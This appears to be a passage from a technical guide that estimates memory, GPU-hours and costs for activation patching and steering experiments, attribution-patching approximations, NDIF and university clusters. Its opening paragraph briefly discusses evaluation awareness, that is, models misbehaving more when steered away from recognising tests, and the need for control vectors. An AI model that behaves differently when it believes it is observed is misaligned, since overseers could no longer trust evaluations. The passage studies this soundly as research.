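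Both readings assume that the vectors acted through evaluation awareness. According to a secondhand report by gentic.news, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the method and found that control vectors changed behaviour as much as the vectors designed for evaluation awareness. If the same is true of Claude, we can infer little about its evaluation awareness from the increase in misbehaviour. Checking this would require running many control vectors on Claude.

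## Estimating memory and GPU-hours

The controls that make patching and steering results convincing also multiply the number of runs. Comparing a steering vector with 320 random ones, as Luo and colleagues did, adds 320 sets of runs.

A researcher planning an experiment needs to estimate its memory requirement, which determines how many GPUs (graphics processors) have to share the model, and its GPU-hours, which determine how long the experiment occupies them. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so two GPUs running for three hours use six GPU-hours. Both estimates need only multiplication, but the time estimate depends on assumptions about speed that can easily be wrong by a factor of five.

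### Memory

Researchers usually load a model's weights (also called parameters) as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters therefore take 16, 140 and 810 GB. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU, has 40 or 80 GB of memory, and the standard version of its successor, the H100, has 80 GB. The 8B model fits on one GPU, and the 70B model needs two with 80 GB each. The 405B model needs at least 11, which usually means two machines with eight GPUs each. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) used A100s and H100s to patch models at 16-bit precision or higher, and a 48 GB card for lighter work such as probes.

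Saved activations come on top of the weights. Saving the residual stream after every layer takes

memory = layers × width × 2 bytes × tokens

where the width is the number of entries in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each token takes about 0.26 MB. Saving the output of every attention head takes the same amount again.

During text generation, the software also keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This is the key–value cache. In these Llama models several heads share each key and value, so a layer stores 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values of each token. The table assumes a patching experiment with 200 prompts of 20 tokens, and a steering experiment that generates 32 responses at once, each with 400 tokens including the prompt:

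| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 16 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB |
| Saved residual stream (patching) | 1.0 GB | 5.2 GB | 16.5 GB |
| Key–value cache (steering) | 1.7 GB | 4.2 GB | 6.6 GB |

These additions are small because the texts are short. Saving activations from every layer of Llama 8B for 10 million tokens would take 2.6 TB, so it is better to save only the layers and positions the experiment needs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) computed activations on a machine with two H100s and about 400 GB of RAM. The project used 414 GB of storage in total, which cost less than $10 a month.

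A mean-difference steering vector needs even less space, since the software can keep a running average and discard the individual activations. Feng and colleagues found that extracting the signals for their method took no more GPU memory than ordinary use of the model, because it runs the same forward passes. Extraction took about 15 minutes for Gemma-2-9B on an H100.

Computing gradients takes more memory because the software has to keep many intermediate results from every layer until it works backwards through the model. On the rough assumption that these take 15 times as much space as the saved residual stream, the 4,000 tokens in the patching example would need another 16 GB for Llama 8B and 79 GB for Llama 70B. The 70B model would then no longer fit on two GPUs unless the researcher processed fewer prompts at a time. Some software also computes a gradient for every weight by default,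 which takes as much space as the weights themselves. Patching doesn't use these gradients, so researchers can switch them off.

### Time for a patching sweep

In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A patching sweep therefore needs about

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens per prompt × prompts × sites

where a site is one place to patch, such as a head. The formula leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens, which add little for short prompts. Dividing by the GPU's speed gives the time.

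The examples here assume 100 trillion operations a second per GPU. Nvidia advertises about three times this speed for the A100 and nearly ten times for the H100, but experiments with short prompts and hooks usually run well below the advertised speed.

Llama 8B has 1,024 attention heads. For 200 pairs of prompts with 20 tokens each, patching every head once takes

2 × 8 billion × 20 × 200 × 1,024 ≈ 65,500 trillion operations

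which is 655 seconds, or about 11 minutes. Llama 70B has 5,120 heads:

| Sweep | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each head at all positions together | 11 minutes | 8 GPU-hours |
| Each head at each position separately | 3.6 GPU-hours | 160 GPU-hours |

The larger model needs about 44 times as much compute because each token takes nearly nine times the arithmetic and there are five times as many heads to patch. Also patching in the other direction would double every figure. Gradient-based approximations can reduce the compute needed for large sweeps. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), they took about 24 hours on one GPU, compared with 200 hours for ablating features one at a time.

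These times assume that the GPU processes all 200 prompts in one batch. If the researcher runs them one by one, Llama 8B needs 204,800 forward passes. Assuming the software takes an extra 30 milliseconds per pass to start each step and run the hooks, this would add 1.7 hours to an 11-minute job. Batching the prompts reduces the added time to about 30 seconds.

These GPU-hour estimates also hold only if two GPUs sharing a model are both busy all the time. In a simple set-up, one GPU holds the first half of the layers and the other holds the second half, so each is idle while the other runs. The estimate for Llama 70B would then double from 8 GPU-hours to 16.

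### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP blocks consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are its active parameters. The time formula should use the number of active parameters, but the memory formula should use the total number of parameters, because the next token may use any of the other experts.

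An example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used to score outputs. Assuming it has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, it takes 234 GB at 16 bits, almost 15 times as much as Llama 8B, but needs only about 10 billion operations per token, compared with 16 billion for Llama 8B. OpenAI distributes most of the weights in a 4-bit format, which brings the total below 80 GB, so only researchers who convert them to 16 bits need the full 234 GB.

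A mixture-of-experts model can need several GPUs even though it does little arithmetic, because its inactive parameters also take up memory. Researchers who estimate its memory needs from the active parameters alone may request too few GPUs to load it.

### Time for a steering experiment

Steering experiments usually cost more per prompt than patching because the model has to write a response. Suppose that a researcher tests a steering vector and four controls at 10 layers and 9 strengths. This makes 450 conditions. With 200 prompts per condition and 300 tokens per response, the model writes

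450 × 200 × 300 = 27 million tokens

Real sweeps can be this large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* covered all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, using 40 test prompts for compassion and up to 1,024 tokens per response. Running one of its methods at seven strengths on every layer would generate up to 23 million tokens. Steering worked best in the middle layers, so the paper recommends concentrating on those.

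The formula for patching gives 10.5 GPU-hours for generating 27 million tokens with Llama 70B, but the actual time can be much longer. The model processes a whole prompt in one forward pass but needs another pass for each token it generates. The GPU has to read the weights from memory for every pass, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the model generates 32 responses in a batch, the GPU can read the weights once per pass for all 32.

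The table assumes that a GPU can fetch 3 trillion bytes a second, slightly less than Nvidia advertises for the H100. It gives the minimum GPU-hours for 27 million tokens:

| Responses written together | Llama 8B | Llama 70B on two GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 350 |
| 8 | 5 | 44 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 11 |

Beyond about 32 responses per batch, arithmetic limits the speed, so larger batches no longer help much. Software delays and the key–value cache add to these times. If generation runs at a little over a third of the maximum speed with batches of 32, the 70B model generates 250 tokens per second per GPU and the experiment takes 30 GPU-hours.

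That may be optimistic. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took about five minutes to generate 100 steered responses with Llama 3.3 70B on two H100s. At that rate, 90,000 responses of similar length would take 150 GPU-hours. Gemma 3 27B took about four minutes per 100 responses on a single H100, so 90,000 similar responses would take 60 GPU-hours.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used very little batching in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They tested Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. For Llama-3.1-8B, they tried 15 source layers with 32 target layers on 3,636 examples, generating up to 20 tokens each time, or at most 35 million tokens in total. They report 102 GPU-hours for the evaluation, which works out to at most about 95 tokens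 a second. This speed is typical of a model writing one response at a time, and their original code ran every combination of input and layers separately.

Steering conditions are fairly easy to batch because they differ only in what the hook adds. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) put copies of each prompt into one batch and steered each copy at a different strength, which was 3 to 8 times faster than running the strengths one after another.

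### The cost of scoring

Each of the 90,000 responses also needs a score. Robertson and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B on their own GPU to judge each response on three criteria. Scoring 100 responses took about 30 seconds, so scoring 90,000 would take about 7.5 GPU-hours.

The alternative is to pay a company for each request to its model. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), scoring with DeepSeek cost about $0.10 per 1,000 requests and less than $20 for the whole paper. At that price, 90,000 requests would cost $9, or $27 if each of three criteria needs a separate request.

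Scoring can cost more than this. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which compared steering with fine-tuning, reports that its experiments cost roughly $900 and used about 24 GPU-hours. Even at $4.50 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would have cost only $108, so most of the money probably went on GPT-4o-mini, which judged the outputs.

The computing needed for scoring depends as much on the number of criteria as on the number of responses. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They generated about 128,000 responses per model and scored each on 67 behaviours, for about 8.6 million scores per model. At $0.10 per 1,000 requests and one request per score, this would cost about $860 per model. They instead ran their own judge, Gemma-4-31B, which is much larger than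 the three steered models (4, 7 and 12 billion parameters). In a design like this, scoring can take as much computing as generating the responses.

### What published studies used

Single experiments often take an hour or two. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tested claims about the roles of attention heads, transferring activations took 1 to 2 hours on an A100 for one model and one family of prompts. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports the same figure for each configuration of an intervention. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) allowed 5 A100 GPU-hours for each combination of model, behaviour and steering method, including evaluation.

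The totals are much larger because studies repeat these experiments across many models, tasks and settings. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), for example, used several hundred GPU-hours for steering with sparse autoencoder features. The table compares it with five of the other studies:

| Study | Reported GPU-hours | GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* | 60–80 | A100 |
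| Nadaf | about 250 | H100, H200 |
| *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* | 300–500 | A40 |
| *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | about 500 | A100 |
| Li and colleagues | at least 2,996 | A100, GH200 |
| Robertson and colleagues | about 4,000 | mostly H100 |

GPU-hours on different GPU models are not equivalent. Nadaf's largest steering runs took 10 to 18 hours per language model on an H100, but 6 to 10 hours on an H200, which has more memory and allowed batches twice as large.

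The two largest totals have different causes. Li and colleagues spent much of their GPU time training models, although ten Patchscopes evaluations at 102 GPU-hours each made up about a third of the total. Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and steering strength for 20 concepts in three models, without training any. A standard search tried 50 combinations and repeated this three times. For one concept in Llama 70B, this comes to 25 GPU-hours if no combination occurs twice. Scoring added about 300 GPU-hours to the 3,000 spent generating responses.

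Patching can also be a small part of a project's computing. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) studied small forecasting models. Patching took less than an hour per dataset, while training a single model could take over 100 GPU-hours.

Reported totals often leave something out. Nadaf's table gives 15 to 24 hours per model, and its caption attributes the largest share to patching, but the table has no row for patching and the rows it does have already add up to the total. Li and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound that assumes every experiment worked the first time, and say they most likely used far more. The conference checklist reproduced in the forecasting paper calls for authors to report the computing used by each run, the total, and whether the full project needed more than the reported experiments. Logging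 these figures during a project also makes the next one easier to plan.

### A budget for one project

Consider a project that patches every head of Llama 70B at each position and then runs the steering experiment with 450 conditions. All the figures are estimates:

| Item | Assumptions | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching | 5,120 heads, 20 positions, 200 pairs, one direction, 100 trillion operations a second per GPU | 160 |
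| Steering | 27 million tokens, 250 tokens a second per GPU, scoring through a paid service | 30 |
| One complete run | Everything works the first time | 190 |
| Whole project | Three times the cost of one run | 570 |

The factor of three allows for bugs, failed runs and changes to the design. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives it some support. The paper reports 459 GPU-hours for its experiments and estimates that the full project, with failed runs, took about three times as much. However, that study attacked models for tabular data and did not involve patching or steering. Nadaf's full project took 1.7 to 2.8 times the total in the table, and part of the difference was presumably the missing patching. Robertson and colleagues attribute only 700 of their 4,000 GPU-hours to exploration and development. A factor of three is therefore cautious, but sensible for a researcher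 new to these methods.

Rental prices rose quickly during 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 per GPU-hour on 1 October, according to a customer notice shared on social media and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the new price, 570 GPU-hours cost about $2,570. Scoring all three rounds through a paid service adds $27 to $81 at the DeepSeek price.

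Other providers may charge less. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report from August, cites data from the firm Silicon Data showing that the H100 rate had risen from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3. At $3, the project would cost about $1,700. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites different data showing that rates had risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 since January. Prices in older papers are a poor guide. *FADE* (2025) assumed $1 an hour for an A100 and found some for $0.67.

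The budget is more sensitive to the design and to the speed of generation than to these price differences:

| Change to the project | GPU-hours | Cost at $4.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 570 | $2,570 |
| Steering at the speed Robertson and colleagues reported | 930 | $4,190 |
| Patching in both directions | 1,050 | $4,730 |
| Patching all positions together | 114 | $510 |
| Llama 8B instead of 70B | 21 | $95 |

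According to the fourth row, patching each head at all positions together, in both directions, takes 16 GPU-hours. A researcher can do this first and then test separate positions only for the heads that matter. This leaves many more GPU-hours for controls, but it could miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel out.

The last row shows why so many studies use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The estimate in that row is probably too low for a full study, since Nadaf's total comes to about 42 GPU-hours for each model of this size. Before settling on a budget, a researcher can replace both speed assumptions with measured speeds by timing one batch of patched prompts and one batch of steered responses on the actual GPU, which takes a few minutes.

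## Reducing the cost with approximations and shared model servers

In the example budget for Llama 70B, patching each head at each position separately took most of the GPU time for one complete run. Attribution patching estimates all of those effects from three passes through the model for each pair of prompts. Some of its errors are large, so researchers mainly use it to decide which components to patch exactly.

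### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, starts from the idea that swapping one activation is usually a small change to the whole computation. For a small enough change, the logit difference moves in proportion, and the gradient gives the rate for each entry of the activation. The estimated effect of copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is therefore

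estimate = (*a*(clean) − *a*(corrupted)) · *g*

where *a* is the activation and *g* is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation, measured on the corrupted run.

Suppose a head's output is (2, 1, 0) in the clean run and (−1, 1, 1) in the corrupted run, so the difference is (3, 0, −1). If the gradient is (1.5, 0.8, 0.6), the estimate is

3 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 3.9

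The invented head in the earlier patching example had an exact denoising effect of 4.2, so this estimate would be about 7% too low.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run a backward pass from the corrupted run's logit difference and save the gradient at every activation.
4. Apply the formula at each site.

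One backward pass gives the gradient at every activation in the model, and the last step is only multiplication and addition, so estimating 100,000 effects takes hardly longer than estimating one. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Including one forward pass on each prompt, the total is roughly equivalent to four forward passes per pair of prompts.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster, but admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first and then patch only the important ones at each position. If 20 heads mattered, that would take 3,200 passes, and attribution patching would be 800 times faster.

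Under the Llama 70B budget's assumptions, the estimates for all heads and positions take about 22 seconds of GPU time, compared with 160 GPU-hours for exact patching. But the backward pass needs much more memory, as estimated earlier.

The method also works in the noising direction, using the gradient from the clean run, so one more backward pass gives both sets of estimates. The estimates for separate heads add up to the estimate for all of them together only when the heads are in the same layer, because later heads depend on earlier ones. Each estimate holds everything else fixed, so the method can't reveal interactions such as those between backup heads.

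Researchers can score connections the same way with edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, used it to study how GPT-2 Medium continues a sentence after connecting words such as "so" and "but". Scoring the connections on 32 samples took about a minute on one Nvidia L40, which they report is about 1,000 times faster than exact patching. They then used exact patching on the top-ranked connections, and about 200 of them recovered roughly 90% of the model's logit difference.

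### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Attention often breaks this assumption. With everything else fixed, the weight a head gives to one token follows an S-shaped curve,

weight = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

where *s* is the token's score relative to the others. Suppose *s* is −5 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run. The weight rises from 0.007 to 0.993, a change of 0.987. But the curve is almost flat at −5, with a slope of 0.0066, so the estimated change is only 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066. The head switches from ignoring the token to attending almost entirely to it, yet the estimate captures about 7% of the change. Attention in this flat region is called saturated.

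The estimate can also be too high when the curve is steep at the start and flattens later. Nanda worries less about this error because an exact patch will reveal it, whereas a component that wrongly scores near zero may never get one.

The approximation can also be inaccurate for large changes. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it agreed well with actual patching for head outputs and for the queries, keys and values inside heads, but poorly for the first MLP block and the whole residual stream. He suspected that the cause was LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard length before a component uses it. A small change along the vector's own direction only alters its length, which LayerNorm undoes, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A patch that replaces the whole vector may change it largely in that direction.

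LayerNorm is not the main cause of attribution patching's inaccuracy, at least in GPT-2 Small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions, one without LayerNorm, and found that attribution patching on the residual stream was about equally inaccurate in all three.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified saturated attention and cancellation as two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant. Cancellation happens when an activation pushes the answer up by one route and down by another. The two estimated effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can leave the estimated total close to zero when the true effect is not.

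### Repairs and their cost

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with the average of slopes at several points between the corrupted activation and the clean one. On the S-shaped curve, the slopes at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 average 0.099. This gives an estimate of 0.99, which is almost exactly right.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add a correction for how the slope changes:

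corrected estimate = *g* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

where δ is the change in the activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The software can compute *H*δ without ever building the whole matrix. For large changes, the researcher can split the path into steps and correct each one.

The table applies these methods to the S-shaped curve. It counts the passes needed for one component after the clean and corrupted runs:

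| Method | Estimated change (true value 0.987) | Further passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 0.07 | 1 backward, shared by all components |
| One second-order correction | 0.39 | 1 forward, 2 backward |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 0.99 | 5 forward, 10 backward |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 0.99 | 5 forward, 5 backward |
| Exact patching | 0.987 | 1 forward |

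For a single component, exact patching is the most accurate method and needs less computing than the other accurate ones. Repaired approximations save time only when many components can share the same passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion or more parameters. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the time for edge attribution in the small InterpBench models only from 33.7 to 49.1 seconds per task. Model size accounts for part of the difference, but edge attribution also usually moves the whole input along the path at once, so all the connections share the same passes.

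AtP\*, from Kramár and colleagues, fixes each failure separately. When a query or key changes, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. To handle cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. The repeated passes add about one backward pass per layer, which in an 80-layer model is equivalent to about 160 forward passes per pair of prompts. That is much more than the basic method needs but far less than a full sweep. In their comparison of fast methods, ordinary attribution patching clearly beat the existing alternatives, and AtP\* did better still.

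Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, so a repair inside the patched component does not correct it. When they corrected MLP neurons using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction. This is good evidence against that shortcut, but weaker evidence against AtP\*'s repair for attention, which recomputes the attention weights instead of approximating their curvature.

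They also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the first estimate. On the S-shaped curve, it is 0.33 / 0.066, or about 5. A score near or above 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In Llama-3.1-8B, their five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82%. But if a flagged component needs its own set of passes, exact patching makes more sense.

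A few exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the estimates' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, chosen to cover both high and low estimates, and shift all the unpatched estimates by the sample's median error. They use the remaining time to patch the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

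The saving in computation is greater for average effects over many prompts, because each component's error tends to recur. On a factual completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in these averages by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues project that learning the corrections reduces total computation only in analyses of a few thousand prompts or more.

### How well the estimates match exact patching

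The accuracy of the estimates varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, where it was not statistically significant. In some tests, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too low in later ones. Nanda had expected the method to work best near the end of a model, but given these results, it isn't safe to trust estimates for late layers without checking them.

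The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. An approximation can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong about a few components, possibly the ones of most interest.

In the InterpBench models, where the correct circuit is known, most errors were missed connections rather than false ones: 72% for edge attribution patching and 75% for the version with integrated gradients. Yin and colleagues also tested a faster method that uses regression to predict each component's activation from earlier ones. It took 16.3 seconds per task and was about as accurate, but it uses no interventions, so any connections it found in a new model would be associations that still need a causal test.

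Exact patching of single components is not always the better way to choose a set of them. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, studied cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLP blocks with many simpler features. They selected features by a gradient-based estimate or by ablating one feature at a time, then measured how far the model's output moved from the original when it kept only the selected features. The table gives the divergence on the indirect object task, where lower is better:

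| Model and method | 50 features kept | 200 features kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gradient estimate | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one-at-a-time ablation | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, gradient estimate | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, one-at-a-time ablation | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Ablation was slightly better for the smaller sets and much worse for the larger ones. In Llama, only about 255 of the 4,188 features active on a typical prompt had any measured effect when ablated alone, so the ranking of the others was essentially random. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between features. The single-feature results may well have been correct, but they did not show which features the model needs together.

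The gradient method also saved less time than the number of passes suggests. Ablation needs more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt, and the gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass, but for 2,000 prompts on one A40 the time fell only from 200 hours to 24. Selecting features by the size of their activations, without gradients, also took about 24 hours, so other parts of the pipeline probably used most of that time. A researcher should therefore time the whole pipeline before promising a speed-up of thousands of times.

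### Rechecking the finalists

A claim about a component should be based on exact patches, preferably on prompts that were not used to choose it. Exact patching takes little compute once the list of candidates is short. In the Llama 70B example, patching 200 candidates on 200 pairs of prompts takes about 19 GPU-minutes.

Rechecking the sites that the estimate selected removes false positives but doesn't find sites that the estimate missed. To check for those, the researcher can also patch a random sample of the discarded sites. If none of 300 sampled sites has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the discarded sites do. With 102,400 sites, that could still mean up to about 1,000, so the sample can show that missed sites are rare but not that there are none. Kramár and colleagues provide a more developed method for bounding the probability of missed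 components.

Because the estimates take little compute, keeping them separate for each prompt is also worthwhile. Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar attribution scores and search for a circuit in each group, which may avoid merging several mechanisms into one circuit. They treat the groups as hypotheses about how the model works and test whether each group's circuit fails on the other groups.

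### Making exact runs cheaper

Several simpler savings also help with exact patching:

| Saving | Main risk | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch groups of sites first | Effects within a group cancel | Split a few groups that showed no effect |
| Recompute only the later layers | The saved state belongs to another layer or prompt | Restart without a patch and compare the output |
| Process many prompts together | Padding moves the patch to the wrong token | Run one prompt alone and in a batch |
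| Use a smaller model | The result does not hold in the larger one | Repeat the final tests on the larger model |
| Store weights in 8 or 4 bits | The compressed model behaves differently | Repeat the main results at 16 bits |

A patch at layer 60 of 80 leaves everything before that layer unchanged, so the patched run can start at layer 60 from the saved residual stream. If the patched sites are spread evenly over the layers, skipping the earlier layers roughly halves the compute, from 160 GPU-hours to 80 in the Llama 70B example. Standard libraries don't always do this automatically.

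A batch can also hold copies of one prompt, as in Nadaf's steering runs, with a different head patched in each copy. Gradients need so much memory that Miao and Kan processed one sample at a time, even with GPT-2 Medium and 48 GB of GPU memory.

A small model is useful for finding mistakes in the code and prompts, but less so for deciding whether to trust an approximation, since the two robot models gave such different results. Miao and Kan repeated their experiment on GPT-2 Large and saw a similar pattern, with fewer connections needed, but that was only a small increase in size within the same model family.

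Lower precision saves memory, but rounding can erase small effects. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If a logit of 12 should rise by 0.02 after a patch, the stored value may not change, in which case the plot will show an effect of zero. Keeping the weights at 16 bits but computing the final logits at 32 bits avoids rounding at the last step and takes little extra memory or computing time, though earlier layers still round their results. Zhang and colleagues used 32-bit exact patching as the reference for judging their estimates. Miao and Kan suggest lower precision as a way to fit larger models but did not test it.

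Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits shrinks Llama 70B from 140 GB to about 70 or 35 GB. The results then strictly apply only to the compressed model, but that may be good enough for a first search.

### Sending the experiment to a shared model

As mentioned earlier, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs interventions on models it hosts, so researchers don't have to load the model at all. They send it experiments written with NNsight, a Python library. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes what happens to an experiment:

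1. On the researcher's computer, NNsight records which activations to read or change, and how the results depend on one another. This record is called an intervention graph. Nothing runs until the block of code is complete.
2. If the code includes the setting `remote=True`, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF's server.
3. The server passes it to the GPUs that hold the chosen model. When a model is split over several GPUs, each receives the whole graph but handles only its own share of the weights.
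4. NDIF gathers the results and puts them in online storage, where the researcher can collect them.

Without the remote setting, the same code runs locally, so a researcher can test an experiment with GPT-2 on a laptop before running it remotely on a much larger model. The graph can include gradients, so attribution patching can also run remotely, as can training loops and changes to the weights.

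It is best to do as much of the calculation as possible on the server, because this can greatly reduce how much a researcher has to download. In the earlier example, the saved residual stream of Llama 70B takes up 5.2 GB, while the logit differences from patching all 5,120 heads on 200 pairs of prompts take up about 4 MB.

NDIF is best suited to pilot studies, attribution patching and exact checks of a short list of candidates, because a remote sweep takes as many GPU-hours as a local one and the service has other users. A sweep that generates millions of tokens is usually better run on GPUs reserved for the project.

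NDIF also offers a limited choice of models, because it gives each one its own set of GPUs and can keep only so many loaded at once. Before building a study around one model, a researcher should check whether NDIF currently hosts it, whether they are eligible for an account, and how long a single job may run. For a study lasting several months, a second way to run the model is sensible in case NDIF stops hosting it.

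Steering experiments spend most of their time generating text, so a fast inference engine such as vLLM can help more than a remote server. These engines keep the GPU busy by adding new prompts to the batch as earlier ones finish. They also merge several operations into one, which can remove the point where a hook would attach, so adding a vector between layers is usually easier than changing a single head. Before a long run, researchers should steer a few prompts in both the engine and ordinary research software and compare the logits. If the engine's steered logits exactly match its unsteered ones, it has probably skipped the hook.

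## Using a university cluster

The 160-GPU-hour patching sweep of Llama 70B is a fairly small job for a university cluster. Getting two 80 GB GPUs at the same time is often harder than getting enough GPU-hours.

### How a cluster shares its machines

A cluster is a group of computers, called nodes, that share storage and a network. Researchers edit code and copy files on a login node, but the GPUs are in separate compute nodes. To use them, a researcher submits a job, which is a script with a list of what it needs, such as two GPUs, 160 GB of memory and five hours of running time. A scheduler, usually Slurm, puts the job in a queue and starts it when suitable nodes are free.

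Access usually depends on a faculty member, the principal investigator (PI), so a student normally starts by asking a supervisor to request it. At the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), each PI gets a yearly allowance, which the group's jobs draw on.

Some groups buy their own nodes and let the university run them. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Facilities, equipment, and other resources* describes one such service, Blanca, and a shared cluster, Alpine. Other researchers can often borrow group-owned nodes when the owners aren't using them. On the University of Washington's cluster, Hyak, owners can take their nodes back immediately, according to the university's *GPUs for machine learning*. The scheduler then stops the borrower's job, which is called preemption.

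Many clusters also use fair-share priority, which moves a group down the queue after it has used a lot of computing time. In one of Slurm's formulas, the fair-share part of a job's priority is

2^(−*usage* / *share*)

where *usage* is the fraction of the cluster's time that the group has used recently and *share* is the fraction it is entitled to. A group with a 2% share starts at 1, drops to 0.5 after using 2% and drops to 0.125 after using 6%. Older use gradually counts for less. A group that runs everything in the weeks before a deadline may therefore wait longest for its last experiments.

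Every job also has a time limit. Old Dominion University, in Virginia, allows up to seven days on its 80 GB A100s. It has separate queues for jobs of up to two hours, which get high priority but are stopped at the limit even if unfinished. Schedulers can run a short job on free nodes while a larger job waits for more nodes, so requesting only a little more time than a job needs can help it start sooner.

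### Terms at four universities

The GPUs and the rules differ a lot between universities. NJIT lists its hardware in *Wulver* and its prices in *Intro to Wulver I* (2026), and the University of Manitoba gives its terms in *UManitoba HPC (Grex) resource allocation call 2025-2026*.

| University | GPUs | Terms for research groups | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NJIT | 100 A100s with 80 GB each | 300,000 free service units per PI per year, then $0.005 per unit | Through a PI, or about 2,500 units each for a course |
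| Manitoba | 8 V100s and 4 L40S cards, plus 34 GPUs that groups own | No charge, and no reserved GPU time | Through a PI's group |
| Washington | Nodes bought by groups or with student fees | Free trial, own nodes, and other owners' idle nodes | Free for their own study and research, but not for faculty projects or classes |
| Colorado Boulder | 23 nodes with several L40, A100 or AMD MI100 GPUs each, and 2 Grace Hopper nodes | Shared use of Alpine, or their own nodes in Blanca | May use Alpine |

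The weights of Llama 70B take up 140 GB at 16 bits, which is more than any of Manitoba's general GPU nodes can hold. A node with two L40S cards has 96 GB of GPU memory, and a node with four V100s has at most 128 GB. Llama 8B would fit, and an 8-bit version of the 70B model would fit on the two L40S cards.

NJIT can run the 70B model, and its charges are easy to work out. NJIT's *MIG Job Submission and SU Charges* gives the formula:

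units per hour = max(CPUs, memory in GB / 4) + 16 × (GPU memory in GB / 80)

NJIT also divides some of its A100s into slices, which behave like smaller GPUs and cost less. These are the hourly charges for four possible jobs:

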